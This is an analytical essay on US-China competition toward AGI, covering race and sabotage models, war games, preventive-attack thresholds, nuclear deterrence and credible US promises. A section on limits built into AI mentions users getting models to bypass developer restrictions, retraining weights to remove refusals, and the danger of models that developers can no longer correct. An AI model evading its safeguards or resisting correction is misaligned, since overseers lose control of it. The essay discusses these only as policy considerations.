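Restraint becomes easier if each country can respond to what the other has done. Suppose both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. For simplicity, this calculation ignores the interim returns and uses the lower loss of 10 points, at which restraint failed in the single-round game. A country that breaks the deal gains 16 points only if AGI arrives before the other reacts, but it certainly starts a race that loses it 10. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if AGI has more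 than a 62.5% chance of arriving within one round.

A round in this version is the time one country needs to notice cheating and respond. If that time is shorter than Barnett and Scher's breakout time, a deal could hold even though both sides are tempted to break it. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize ways to share information and verify promises.

### When sabotage is one of the choices

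The first model leaves out China's position behind the leader. If accelerating raised China's chance of winning from 10% at the baseline pace to 20%, China would gain only 8 points, less than even the lower cost. A country in that position has less reason to race and more reason to slow the leader down, which the model doesn't include as an option.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) includes sabotage. In its first model, the United States and China play a single round. Their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds four complications, which the table compares with the race model.

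| Complication | Root's result | Effect in the race model |
|---|---|---|
| "Wonder weapons" that follow an AGI breakthrough | More competition and less stability | Raises *A*. If *A* is 300, racing gains 56, so even a cost of 30 no longer prevents a prisoner's dilemma |
| Repeated rounds | More competition and less stability | Can support restraint if each side notices cheating in time |
| Pre-emptive strikes | More competition and less stability | The model has no attacks |
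| Misuse, loss of control and proliferation, with risks that build up | Possible cooperation to stop AGI from spreading | Raises *c*, which can make restraint stable |

The two papers differ most on the effect of repetition, though both results could be right. Repeated play makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, and much depends on whether a country can recover from a bad round. If successful sabotage gave the attacker a lasting advantage, the victim's retaliation might come too late to matter.

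Root's starting point also assumes that a country gains more from sabotage than it loses, which is far from certain. Mazarr says the threat of sabotage behind MAIM is not credible, and a hidden fault at one American company would barely delay the others. If an attack achieved little and brought retaliation, sabotage would no longer be the better choice against a peaceful rival.

### Would a shared danger bring restraint?

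Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, mainly because a race could lead to war. It adds that rivals could keep pace with an American project by stealing its research, so the United States would take on the dangers of a race without gaining much of a lead.

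In the first table's terms, these writers believe that *c* is large or that *A* − *B* is small. Even if they are right, each country still has to believe that the other will hold back, because a government that expected its rival to cheat would race in the coordination game too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason for pessimism. In a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because the country that waits can expect to survive. A country that stays out of a race to AGI can't expect the same, because its rival may cause a disaster anyway. It would suffer the same damage whether it raced or waited, so fear of that damage doesn't deter it from racing. This is the same effect that made *c* irrelevant once China had accelerated. The effect disappears if two reckless projects are more dangerous than one.

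The paper also assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely, leaving no credible threat of retaliation. That is doubtful as long as China keeps a few dozen usable nuclear warheads. Instead of racing or waiting, Beijing could respond to the same fear with sabotage, as in MAIM.

### What people did in the exercises

RAND ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises the discussions. As in RAND's related exercises, the players took the parts of the US president's most senior security officials, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

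In the first turn of the crisis, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for sensitive or classified data that the government could give to American developers. Players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal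 procedures.

No player in this exercise had to decide what China would do, but in the first turn they faced a situation similar to one Beijing might face, with a rival apparently a year from AGI. They had to judge whether the 12-month target was realistic and how much harm would follow if the rival succeeded. How seriously they considered steps that could destabilise relations with China depended on how much harm they expected. Chinese officials might well divide over the same question, though the exercise can't show which group would prevail.

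RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game that more directly examines when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other side, and how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect its willingness to take risks. RAND presents its conclusions as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater is not yet good evidence about what China would choose. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier game, which deals more broadly with how national leaders would bring AGI into their societies and how AGI would change relations between states.

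In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that a group of academics has been refining since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project supports a common fear that runaway competition will push developers to use unsafe technology. Including companies is an advantage over the two-country models, since a president and a chief executive may want different things.

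### A written scenario: AI 2027

AI 2027, a story about the near future that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, goes into more detail about Chinese thinking. In the story, China is short of chips and about six months behind, and its intelligence services debate when to steal the leading American model. A model stolen at once would soon be out of date, but if they wait for a better one, the American company may improve its security and shut them out.

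They wait, and succeed in early 2027. The US president responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, which do little damage because China has cut its largest data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces towards Taiwan.

The dilemma over timing is plausible, and any thief who could expect to succeed only once would face it. But every decision and result in the story was invented, so it is no evidence that Beijing would behave this way. AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so any agreement between it and the war games isn't independent confirmation.

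### How much the methods can tell us

A model can show that a set of beliefs leads to a particular choice, sometimes a counterintuitive one, but not that anyone holds those beliefs. In the first table, raising the shared cost from 10 to 30 made restraint stable, but nobody has measured that cost. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries value every outcome the same way and know the same facts, which is unlikely because influential people in China doubt that superintelligence is coming.

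War games allow for confusion and disagreement, but their results depend on who plays. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Serving Chinese officials are unlikely to be among them, so the games probably reveal more about how Americans reason, or how they imagine the Chinese reason, than about how Chinese leaders do. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, points out that players' backgrounds create hard-to-measure biases, and that games encourage people to act more than they would in reality. Players can also order a missile strike without risking the loss of a city in retaliation, as a real leader would.

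Despite these problems, in both the models and the exercises a country behaves more aggressively the more it expects to gain from being first. This is built into the condition for racing, it fits Root's result for wonder weapons, and the players in Two Moonshots divided over it. A belief in shared danger tends to favour cooperation in all three, though *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a good reason why it might not.

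RAND published all three, which makes their agreement less impressive. There is much less agreement on whether China would attack. Root's first model ends in sabotage, but he chose the payoffs that produce it. The players in Two Moonshots were advising an American president, so their choices are not direct evidence of what China would do. Running Breakwater with retired Chinese officials playing China would probably teach us more than another model.

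## Why might China hold back?

Root assumed that sabotage is worthwhile, but it may not be for Beijing. China already copies American models on a large scale, yet there is no public evidence that it has damaged an American AI project. It may refrain from sabotage even if the US lead grows. That choice depends largely on what its leaders believe about AI and war, which outsiders have to infer from public statements or from theory about how states behave.

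### What raises the pressure to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes four variables from a revised version of the paper. The right-hand column below applies them to China.

| Variable | Pressure to attack is higher if | In the case of a US lead in AI |
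|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | The shift will be large, fast and lasting | AGI would have to change the economy and the armed forces before China could catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Force can stop the rival's rise | American AI would have to depend on a few sites that China could reach |
| Cost of an attack | The attacker expects to suffer little | Beijing would have to expect little retaliation from a nuclear power |
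| Expected conflict with the rival | War, or crushing demands from a stronger rival, seems inevitable | Beijing would have to see no way of living with a dominant United States |

How dangerous it is for China to wait depends on how quickly AI spreads. If companies and armies take years to make good use of each new model, China has time to adapt. If AI improves itself and changes the military balance within months, waiting becomes much more dangerous. Clark concludes that the risk of war depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the most dramatic predictions about AI seriously.

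Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of their paper, reaches the same conclusions. These are judgements based on a framework, because there have been no wars over AI from which to estimate a probability.

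The finding about monopolies makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows that it works and can see what it would lose if another state got it too. It may also have better weapons than before. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast, usually against a stronger opponent. So if either country attacked, the attacker might well be the United States, trying to stop China from catching up.

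### When an attack would pay

Suppose Chinese leaders are choosing between attacking American AI and waiting. Let *d* be the chance that the United States subjugates China if China waits, and *d*′ the chance if China attacks. *L* is the loss from subjugation, *e* is the chance that the attack starts a major war, *C* is the cost of that war, and *k* covers other costs such as lost trade. An attack pays only if

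**(*d* − *d*′) × *L* > *e* × *C* + *k***

The left side is the danger that the attack removes, and the right side is the harm that it risks.

Suppose war would be exactly as bad as subjugation and an attack had no other downsides. If an attack would cut the chance of subjugation from 30% to 20%, China should hold back if the risk of war is above 10%. If it would cut the chance from 90% to 30%, the threshold rises to 60%. A government that sees subjugation as nearly certain and has an effective weapon could therefore rationally accept a much higher risk of war than a government with milder fears.

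The threshold also depends on which outcome Beijing dreads more:

| Chance of subjugation | War half as bad as subjugation | War equally bad | War twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 30% to 20% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Falls from 90% to 30% | No risk is too high | 60% | 30% |

Leaders who expect to survive American dominance but not a nuclear war belong in the last column. But leaders who think the Communist Party would lose power either way may not see much difference between the two.

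Beijing would also have less reason to hold back if it thought war might come anyway, because only the added risk counts against attacking. Suppose an attack carries a 25% risk of war. That is far above the 10% threshold in the first case, where Beijing's fears are milder. But if Beijing already expects a 20% chance of war while it waits, attacking adds only five percentage points and would be worth the risk. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore make an attack on AI more attractive even if nothing about AI had changed.

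The inequality shows which beliefs matter, and that weak and strong fears lead to very different decisions. But nobody can measure the probabilities in it, and China's leaders are unlikely to decide by formal calculation.

### Why theft is different

The same condition explains why China shows so little restraint about copying American models. Stealing a model might lower the chance of subjugation only slightly, say from 30% to 27%, and carry a 0.5% risk of war. If war and subjugation are equally bad, theft would still be clearly worthwhile, because the three-point reduction in the chance of subjugation is six times the risk of war. China also gets a useful model, a benefit not included in the condition.

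Covert sabotage is a harder choice. A hidden fault at one American company might lower the danger from 30% to 29%, because its competitors would continue their work. If discovery carried a 2% chance of leading to war, the operation would not be worth it. Beijing might therefore leave American training runs alone because the benefit is small, while its hackers keep stealing whatever they can.

Successful theft also makes force less attractive. If regularly copying US models has already cut the danger from 30% to 15%, a missile strike would remove less of it. China would have reason to stop stealing only if the models became too hard to reach, the penalties grew much larger, or it got something better in exchange.

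### What Beijing says about AI

Most Chinese AI policy is about industry. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to RAND's *Full Stack*, Beijing wants a $100 billion AI industry by then, and more than $1 trillion of extra value in other industries, including health care, manufacturing and farming. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Beijing would probably have chosen other targets if it thought AI was about to decide the balance of power.

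Xi Jinping's statements emphasize security more, but the security problem they mainly address is China's dependence on foreign technology. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he called for "self-reliance" and for AI hardware and software that China can control itself. RAND describes working around American chip restrictions as a main concern of Chinese AI policy.

In April 2023 the Politburo urged officials to pay attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. The ambiguity matters because a general-purpose model that helps run a factory is much less frightening than AGI.

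Some prominent people in China advocate building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, proposed in 2023 that the state give it the same priority as "two bombs, one satellite", China's nuclear and space programme under Mao. But Zhu doubts that large language models are the right route to AGI, so his proposal doesn't imply that he fears what American companies are building. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the real goal. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so he had a commercial interest in promoting AI.

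CNAS considers four competing interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-changing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never. Rendall and colleagues likewise wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

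Chinese leaders may have a strong reason to hold back if they doubt that the United States would subjugate China through AI. To do so, the United States would have to build a system far ahead of China's, gain a decisive advantage from it, and use that advantage to subjugate China. A Chinese official who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the overall chance of subjugation at 12.5%. An attack that halved that chance would justify a war risk of only about 6%. If the official instead gave each step a 90% chance, the overall chance would be about 73%, and the same attack would justify a war risk of about 36%.

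China might hold back if its leaders doubt that a US lead in AI would bring a large military advantage. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that superior intelligence helps less on the battlefield than people think, because opponents learn to be unpredictable and a well-prepared defence is hard to break even with a better plan. Germany beat France in 1940 by sending its tanks through the Ardennes. An AI might have identified this as Germany's best option, but it would still have been a gamble. In Ukraine, each new use of drones has soon met with jammers or nets. Weisiger expects preventive war over AGI to be unlikely as long as policymakers share this view.

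The argument that China might hold back is weakest where it relies on current Chinese beliefs about AI. Those beliefs could change quickly, as beliefs about AI have in the United States. Official texts are also poor evidence of private fears, because Beijing writes industrial plans to direct officials and investment and would have no reason to admit in them that it felt helpless.

It could be more dangerous for Chinese leaders to start taking superintelligence seriously late than early. If they dismissed it until an American system did something alarming, such as breaking into a military network they had thought secure, they would have to decide quickly how to respond while already far behind. If a Chinese developer automated its own research, that might convince them earlier, and would also give them a reason to race instead of attack.

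### Would nuclear weapons keep China safe?

China may not need to stop an American lead if its nuclear weapons would protect it anyway. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He thinks a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities would remain dangerous to invade, even for an army with swarms of AI-controlled drones, and could resist extortion over its vital interests.

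Fearon tests this by imagining what AGI might do and how a country without it could respond. If AGI gave an attacker nearly perfect missile defences, the country without AGI could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities ahead of time, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but says nuclear weapons might not be among anyone's top five problems by then.

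He also points out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, an attack on another country's whole arsenal. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day, but a disarming strike happens once, under conditions that no simulation fully captures. Even a perfect forecaster could not predict the plans of a general who chose them by tossing a coin in private.

A rough calculation suggests that the United States would need a nearly perfect chance of disabling each Chinese nuclear warhead to be confident of disabling them all. Public estimates gave China about 600 warheads in 2025. If the United States had a 99% chance of disabling each one, and the chances were independent, about six would survive on average, and the chance of disabling all of them would be only 0.2%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, at least one would remain usable nearly half the time.

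But the chances might not be independent. A hidden fault in the command system could disable hundreds of warheads at once, and a new way of finding submarines would expose the whole fleet. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that AI might locate both submarines and mobile launchers, or make possible a missile shield that stops every missile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme version of this view, in which the leading superpower can eventually neutralise any rival quickly and with almost no losses of its own.

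Fearon objects to such scenarios because anyone free to imagine any capability can defeat every defence on paper. That objection seems fair for the first AGI systems, which would face defences that China had spent decades preparing. It is much less reassuring about a superintelligence with several years' lead.

China's leaders might also attack over a threat that doesn't exist. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". China's leaders would then no longer see their nuclear weapons as a reason to wait, and would believe they had to use them before losing them.

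Nuclear weapons also do not protect everything Beijing values. China could not credibly threaten nuclear war over lost export markets or a foreign influence campaign that slowly turned citizens against the Party. Fearon himself expects AGI to make mass subversion easier. Weisiger is more sceptical, arguing that no message, however well written, can persuade people to act against their core interests, and that Chinese citizens who suspected American AI propaganda might become more nationalistic.

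Beijing can reduce most of these weaknesses without attacking anyone, by building more warheads, hiding them better and finding other ways to deliver them. Fearon accepts that such an arms race would be expensive and would bring dangers of its own. But as long as China's leaders still found their deterrent convincing, it would probably be safer for them than bombing targets in Tennessee. An American breakthrough in tracking submarines, especially alongside a large new missile shield, would do the most to change their minds.

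### Catching up without a fight

China has trailed the United States closely in AI for years, and its leaders may expect this to continue. RAND thought in 2025 that China would probably remain at least a close second, helped by private competition and state investment. If it does, the United States will never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, and an attack would risk a position that China already finds tolerable. Delaney lists this among the main reasons China might not attack.

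Following can even have advantages. RAND (2026) describes national competition in AI as five related races, including those to develop AGI, gain military power and adopt AI throughout the economy. It also argues that the value of AI depends on what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country that waited a year, watched others make harmful mistakes and then adopted AI more carefully could gain more from it. China's targets for adoption suit this approach well.

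A constant lag becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. If China stayed four months behind while automated research made American progress ten times faster, those four months would contain as much progress as forty months do today. China would also still be short of chips.

Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies also suggests that a follower may be attacked when it is about to catch up. If Washington had AGI and saw that China was a few months away from it, Washington could be more tempted to strike than Beijing had ever been while it was behind. China would then have to worry about attacks on its own data centres, even if its plans were peaceful.

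China's expectation of catching up could disappear suddenly. If American developers stopped others from distilling their models, and Chinese models fell from six months behind to two years behind, Beijing would lose its most reassuring reason to wait. Better Chinese chips would strengthen the expectation.

### Failure and retaliation

China might hold back because an attack could achieve too little to justify risking a war. If American developers could soon rebuild, *d*′ would be almost as high as *d*. It could even be higher, because an American government that won the race after being attacked would have much less reason to treat China gently than if it had won in peace.

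The revised paper that Clark quotes recommends spreading US AI work across hardened sites, which would strengthen this reason for restraint. Putting most of the research in one place would weaken it. If China were close behind, even a short delay to US work could remove the danger, but if China were years behind and desperate, it would gain much less from the delay.

Fear of retaliation best deters attacks that are clearly deliberate. Mueller notes that a large physical strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden, so threats of punishment do less to prevent them. Beijing could also test American tolerance with small operations first. If Washington didn't respond to one, Chinese officials would have reason to lower their estimate of *e* for the next.

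Leaders who feel cornered may ignore the threat of retaliation. Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, think that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. But they add that such leaders would also have to believe they could avoid a general war, because losing one could bring about the fate they feared. It would be hard for Beijing to hold both beliefs about the United States, because it would have to be terrified of American power after AGI without being very worried about the power America already has.

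### Trade and stability at home

China's leaders have more immediate concerns than superintelligence, such as jobs that depend on exports and the coming party congress. An attack on American companies would bring sanctions even if it did not lead to war. It would also endanger the economic growth that Beijing wants from AI.

These costs matter most when China's fear of the United States is moderate. Suppose war would be as bad for China as subjugation, and the other costs of an attack would be 5% as bad. If an attack would cut the danger of subjugation from 30% to 20%, the other costs lower the risk of war China would accept from 10% to 5%. If it would cut the danger from 90% to 30%, they lower the acceptable risk only from 60% to 55%. The prospect of losing trade could therefore help keep the peace for years but have little effect in a crisis that made China much more afraid.

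The United States can weaken this reason for restraint even through trade policies unrelated to AI, because each new tariff or export ban leaves China with less trade to lose. If the two economies separated almost completely, *k* would be close to zero before any crisis began.

Domestic politics could also push China toward an attack. A leader who had told the public for years that China was becoming the equal of the United States might find it hard to accept a visible defeat in AI, particularly if rivals in the Party blamed him for it. But he could respond in ways that would be easier to survive politically than a failed attack, such as spending more on Chinese chips or declaring that the Americans had exaggerated their success.

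## What could the US promise or offer?

An attack would make the most sense to Chinese leaders who expected the United States to crush China once it was far enough ahead. If Washington has no such plan, it would want Beijing to know that, but saying so would prove little, because a government with such a plan would say the same thing.

### Why states fight over deals they would both accept

War is costly, so two governments could almost always find a settlement that left both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that governments hide their strength and bluff about what they would fight for. Another, which political scientists call the commitment problem, is that neither can be sure the other will keep the deal later.

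The problem is worst when one state is rising quickly. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would like the rising one to promise not to exploit the other, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

A rising state can try to prevent war by offering its rival concessions. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the rising state must promise at least as much as the rival could secure by fighting now. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising state will want to break that promise later.

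Suppose the United States and China divide something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war now would leave China with 35 a year and the United States with 45, and destroy the rest. Both would do better with a lasting split that gave China 45 and the United States 55. But if the United States becomes dominant after one year, it can leave China with 5 a year from then on. Even if Washington gave China everything in the first year, China would get 145 in total, compared with 350 from fighting.

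Now suppose that what China could secure by fighting falls from 35 to 5 in equal steps over five years. Each year, Washington only has to make up for what China loses by waiting one more year. That takes 89 in the first year and less in each later year, so a bargain is possible, but Washington would have to give up a lot.

A bargain is also possible after a sudden shift if China can't gain much by fighting. If war would get China only 10 a year, or 100 in total, a payment of 55 in the first year would be enough. AI is closer to this case, since even a large missile attack might delay American developers by only a few months.

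*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of war. The risk looks smaller if power shifts gradually or Chinese attacks would achieve little.

### Promises not to "trample"

Beijing might fear most that the United States would use an AI-based decisive strategic advantage to threaten China's survival as a state. Patell and Guest (2026) call this "trampling" in *Demonstrating Restraint*, and look for ways the US could credibly promise not to do it. They find two general obstacles. A penalty for breaking that promise may seem large today but trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because a new president may want different things, or the same president may become more aggressive once dominance is within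 reach.

In their model, the US can't easily prove that it is sincere. Suppose an aggressive American government values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 by breaking a public promise. It will make the promise, wait until it is dominant and then break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so Beijing can't tell from the promise which kind of government it faces. The promise is credible only if the aggressive government would lose at least 100 by breaking it.

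The table summarises the main measures they consider, apart from limits on the AI systems themselves.

| Measure | Why Beijing might believe it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise to respect other states' sovereignty | Breaking it would damage the US reputation | American voters may not care, and other states may have no way left to punish a dominant country |
| Costly gestures of goodwill | Washington gives up something of value | An aggressive government would pay too, because avoiding a war lets it reach dominance |
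| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact gives fresh evidence of US intentions | Talk is cheap and says little about how a much stronger country would behave |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | They built the record before the question arose | Power may change them |
| More oversight by Congress | A president who wanted to strike first would face more resistance | A quick or covert strike might escape the rules |
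| American assets held by a third party (escrow) | The holder can seize them if the United States tramples anyone | The assets may be worth too little, or the United States may take them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | They can't carry out a first strike | They must make up much of the arsenal, and either side might fool their sensors |
| Automatic penalties, such as cutting power to military data centres after a first strike | No American official has to agree to the punishment | A false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States could build new systems without the trigger |

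Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote strict rules for AI-designed weapons, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. Laws could also be too narrow. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations lasting more than a week, so it might not have covered a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which could be over in hours.

Escrow is the most interesting idea, because it gives the United States a material reason to keep its promises. Patell and Guest suggest storing American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as the deal held. The chips would have no return date, so the United States could never break the deal without risking them.

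The deposit would have to be huge, though. By the earlier calculation, losing a fifth of its compute would set the United States back by about two months, which would hardly deter a government on the verge of dominance. A deposit large enough to deter it would give a foreign government control of much of American AI, which Patell and Guest consider very unlikely under present politics.

A US promise is more likely to work if Beijing already has some doubt that the US would use a lead in AI to trample China. The promise then only has to reduce Beijing's fear enough that an attack no longer seems worth the risk. If China expects to catch up, the promise may not have to last forever.

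That seems right, but it means promises work best when the danger of war is already low. They would have the least effect on a Chinese government convinced it was about to lose everything.

### Limits built into the AI

If an American president tried to break a promise, perhaps the AI could refuse to help. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. A model trained this way would refuse to plan an attack on China's political system or design a weapon for a disarming strike.

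A second approach is to build models without the dangerous skills. Special hardware might enforce this by restricting what chips can run, but its designers think it could take several years to develop.

In their strongest form, such limits would avoid the commitment problem, because the United States would lose the ability to trample anyone. There are four difficulties:

- **Reliability.** Users regularly get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent.
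- **Proof.** Beijing would have to inspect the models it knew about and also be sure that no secret ones existed. Anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to drop its refusals, so an inspection soon goes out of date.
- **Ordinary science.** A model that refuses all weapons work could still help invent a material or sensor that the armed forces then use. Blocking that too would mean giving up a lot of useful research.
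- **Successors.** A restricted model might help to build an unrestricted one. It would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same limits.

Making the rule impossible to remove would fix the last problem but could create a worse one. Developers want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and they would lose that ability. Someone could also use the same method to lock in much worse principles than sovereignty.

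In a weaker but more practical version, Washington could publish the rule, restrict access to models without it, and require a public process for changing it. Officials could still get around these measures, but doing so would take time and involve more people, some of whom might object or leak. The measures would be useful evidence of American intentions, and Washington would give up very little by adopting them.

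### Other ways to keep Beijing from attacking

The other proposals address different Chinese motives.

| Proposal | Chinese motive it addresses | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mazarr's restraint, assurance and resilience | Fear of an American attack on Chinese AI, and of sudden domination | Gives up the option of striking first, and pays for defences across society |
| AGI Rideout | Hope that an attack would work | Spare capacity and protection that make AI development less efficient |
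| Shared benefits or access | Fear of ending up with nothing | Money if it shares products, and part of its lead if it shares technology |
| Verified joint slowdown | Fear of the shift in power itself, and of losing control of AI | Later benefits from AI, and inspectors inside its companies |
| Threat of severe retaliation | Belief that an attack would be cheap | Risk of a major war if China attacks anyway |

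Under **Mazarr's** strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the US and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, and prepare their societies for AI-related disasters. Mazarr admits the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He relies more on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment threatens China with total defeat.

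If he is right, the commitment problem largely goes away, as it did in the example where power shifted over five years. If AI research speeds up suddenly, the problem comes back, and a promise not to bomb Chinese data centres would do little to reassure a government that feared American domination. The promise would also conflict with CNAS's advice that Washington rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI project.

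In **AGI Rideout**, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to survive the arrival of AGI in good shape, whether or not it gets there first. They would make American AI harder to knock out and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals build them. This approach does not depend on trust, and it would give China less to gain from attacking, but China would have just as much to fear from American success.

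Protection is difficult because an attacker can choose the weakest point. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that a defence with gaps may achieve little, while a complete one is expensive and must be paid for in advance. Some protective measures could also alarm Beijing, but spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks threaten nobody, so they are a sensible place to start.

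**Sharing** can mean giving China cheap medicines and access to American models, or giving it the technology itself. The US could cut off access to products once it no longer needed China's restraint, but it couldn't take back model weights or technical knowledge. Sharing technology is therefore a much more believable offer. It is also a much bigger concession, because it shrinks the American lead.

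In the earlier model of an AI race, a country gained 16 by accelerating alone, which was more than the shared cost of 10. If sharing raised the value of second place from 20 to 60, the gain would fall to 8, below the cost, and neither country would want to start a race. But both would have to believe that the winner would share.

**A joint slowdown** would address the problem most directly, because power would shift more slowly, but it would also be the hardest to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, describe AI as being in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would need to see each country's commercial and military secrets. They instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This would make a rival's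 military AI easier to monitor, but it wouldn't stop a civilian project from giving its owner a decisive advantage.

The two governments would also disagree about the terms of a pause. An equal pause would preserve the American lead, and the US would have to give up that lead under a pause that let China catch up.

**Retaliation** is easy to threaten because the United States already has the forces, but the threat does little to deter sabotage that Washington can't trace. Mueller thinks answering in kind wouldn't be enough, since a country losing the race might gladly lose its own AI projects if the leader lost its projects too. The threatened punishment would have to be harsher, which makes the threat less believable as a response to a small attack. Threatening retaliation also does nothing about the despair that can lead a country to attack a stronger one. Japan's leaders attacked the United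 States in 1941 knowing that it was stronger, because they thought their position would only get worse.

Threatening retaliation and building resilience would make an attack less appealing to China, while the other offers would give it more reason to wait. Washington could combine these approaches, but it would have to be careful with the threats. If Beijing already fears domination, it may read them as a sign of it.

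### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when neither side knows how far the other has got (Kreps and colleagues). She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other's strength and went through one crisis after another. Faster development would shorten that period. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so make fewer mistakes.

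Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. Each country would have to see roughly how well the other's models performed and how much compute went into them. She accepts that opening up alone might put a country at a disadvantage. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so her "faster" might still be slow to people who expect it this decade.

Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety testing, and that more speed would make accidents and crises more likely.

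Powell's argument counts against Kreps too. In the earlier example, the sudden shift in power ruined the bargain even though both sides knew exactly what was coming. Less uncertainty doesn't help a country that can see it is about to lose. Speed could still be stabilising if both countries reached AGI at about the same time. It could also be stabilising if the change came too quickly for Beijing to organise an attack, though that would be a strange kind of stability to aim for.

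Her case for openness is better than her case for speed, because publishing test results and compute figures would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack whether AI development is fast or slow.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi held summits in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September, and expected to meet again in Shenzhen in November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the May summit provided for joint bodies on trade and investment. UA.News' *China and US hold political dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026) reports that the leaders committed at both summits to relations based on "strategic stability", a phrase that doesn't bind either side to anything specific.

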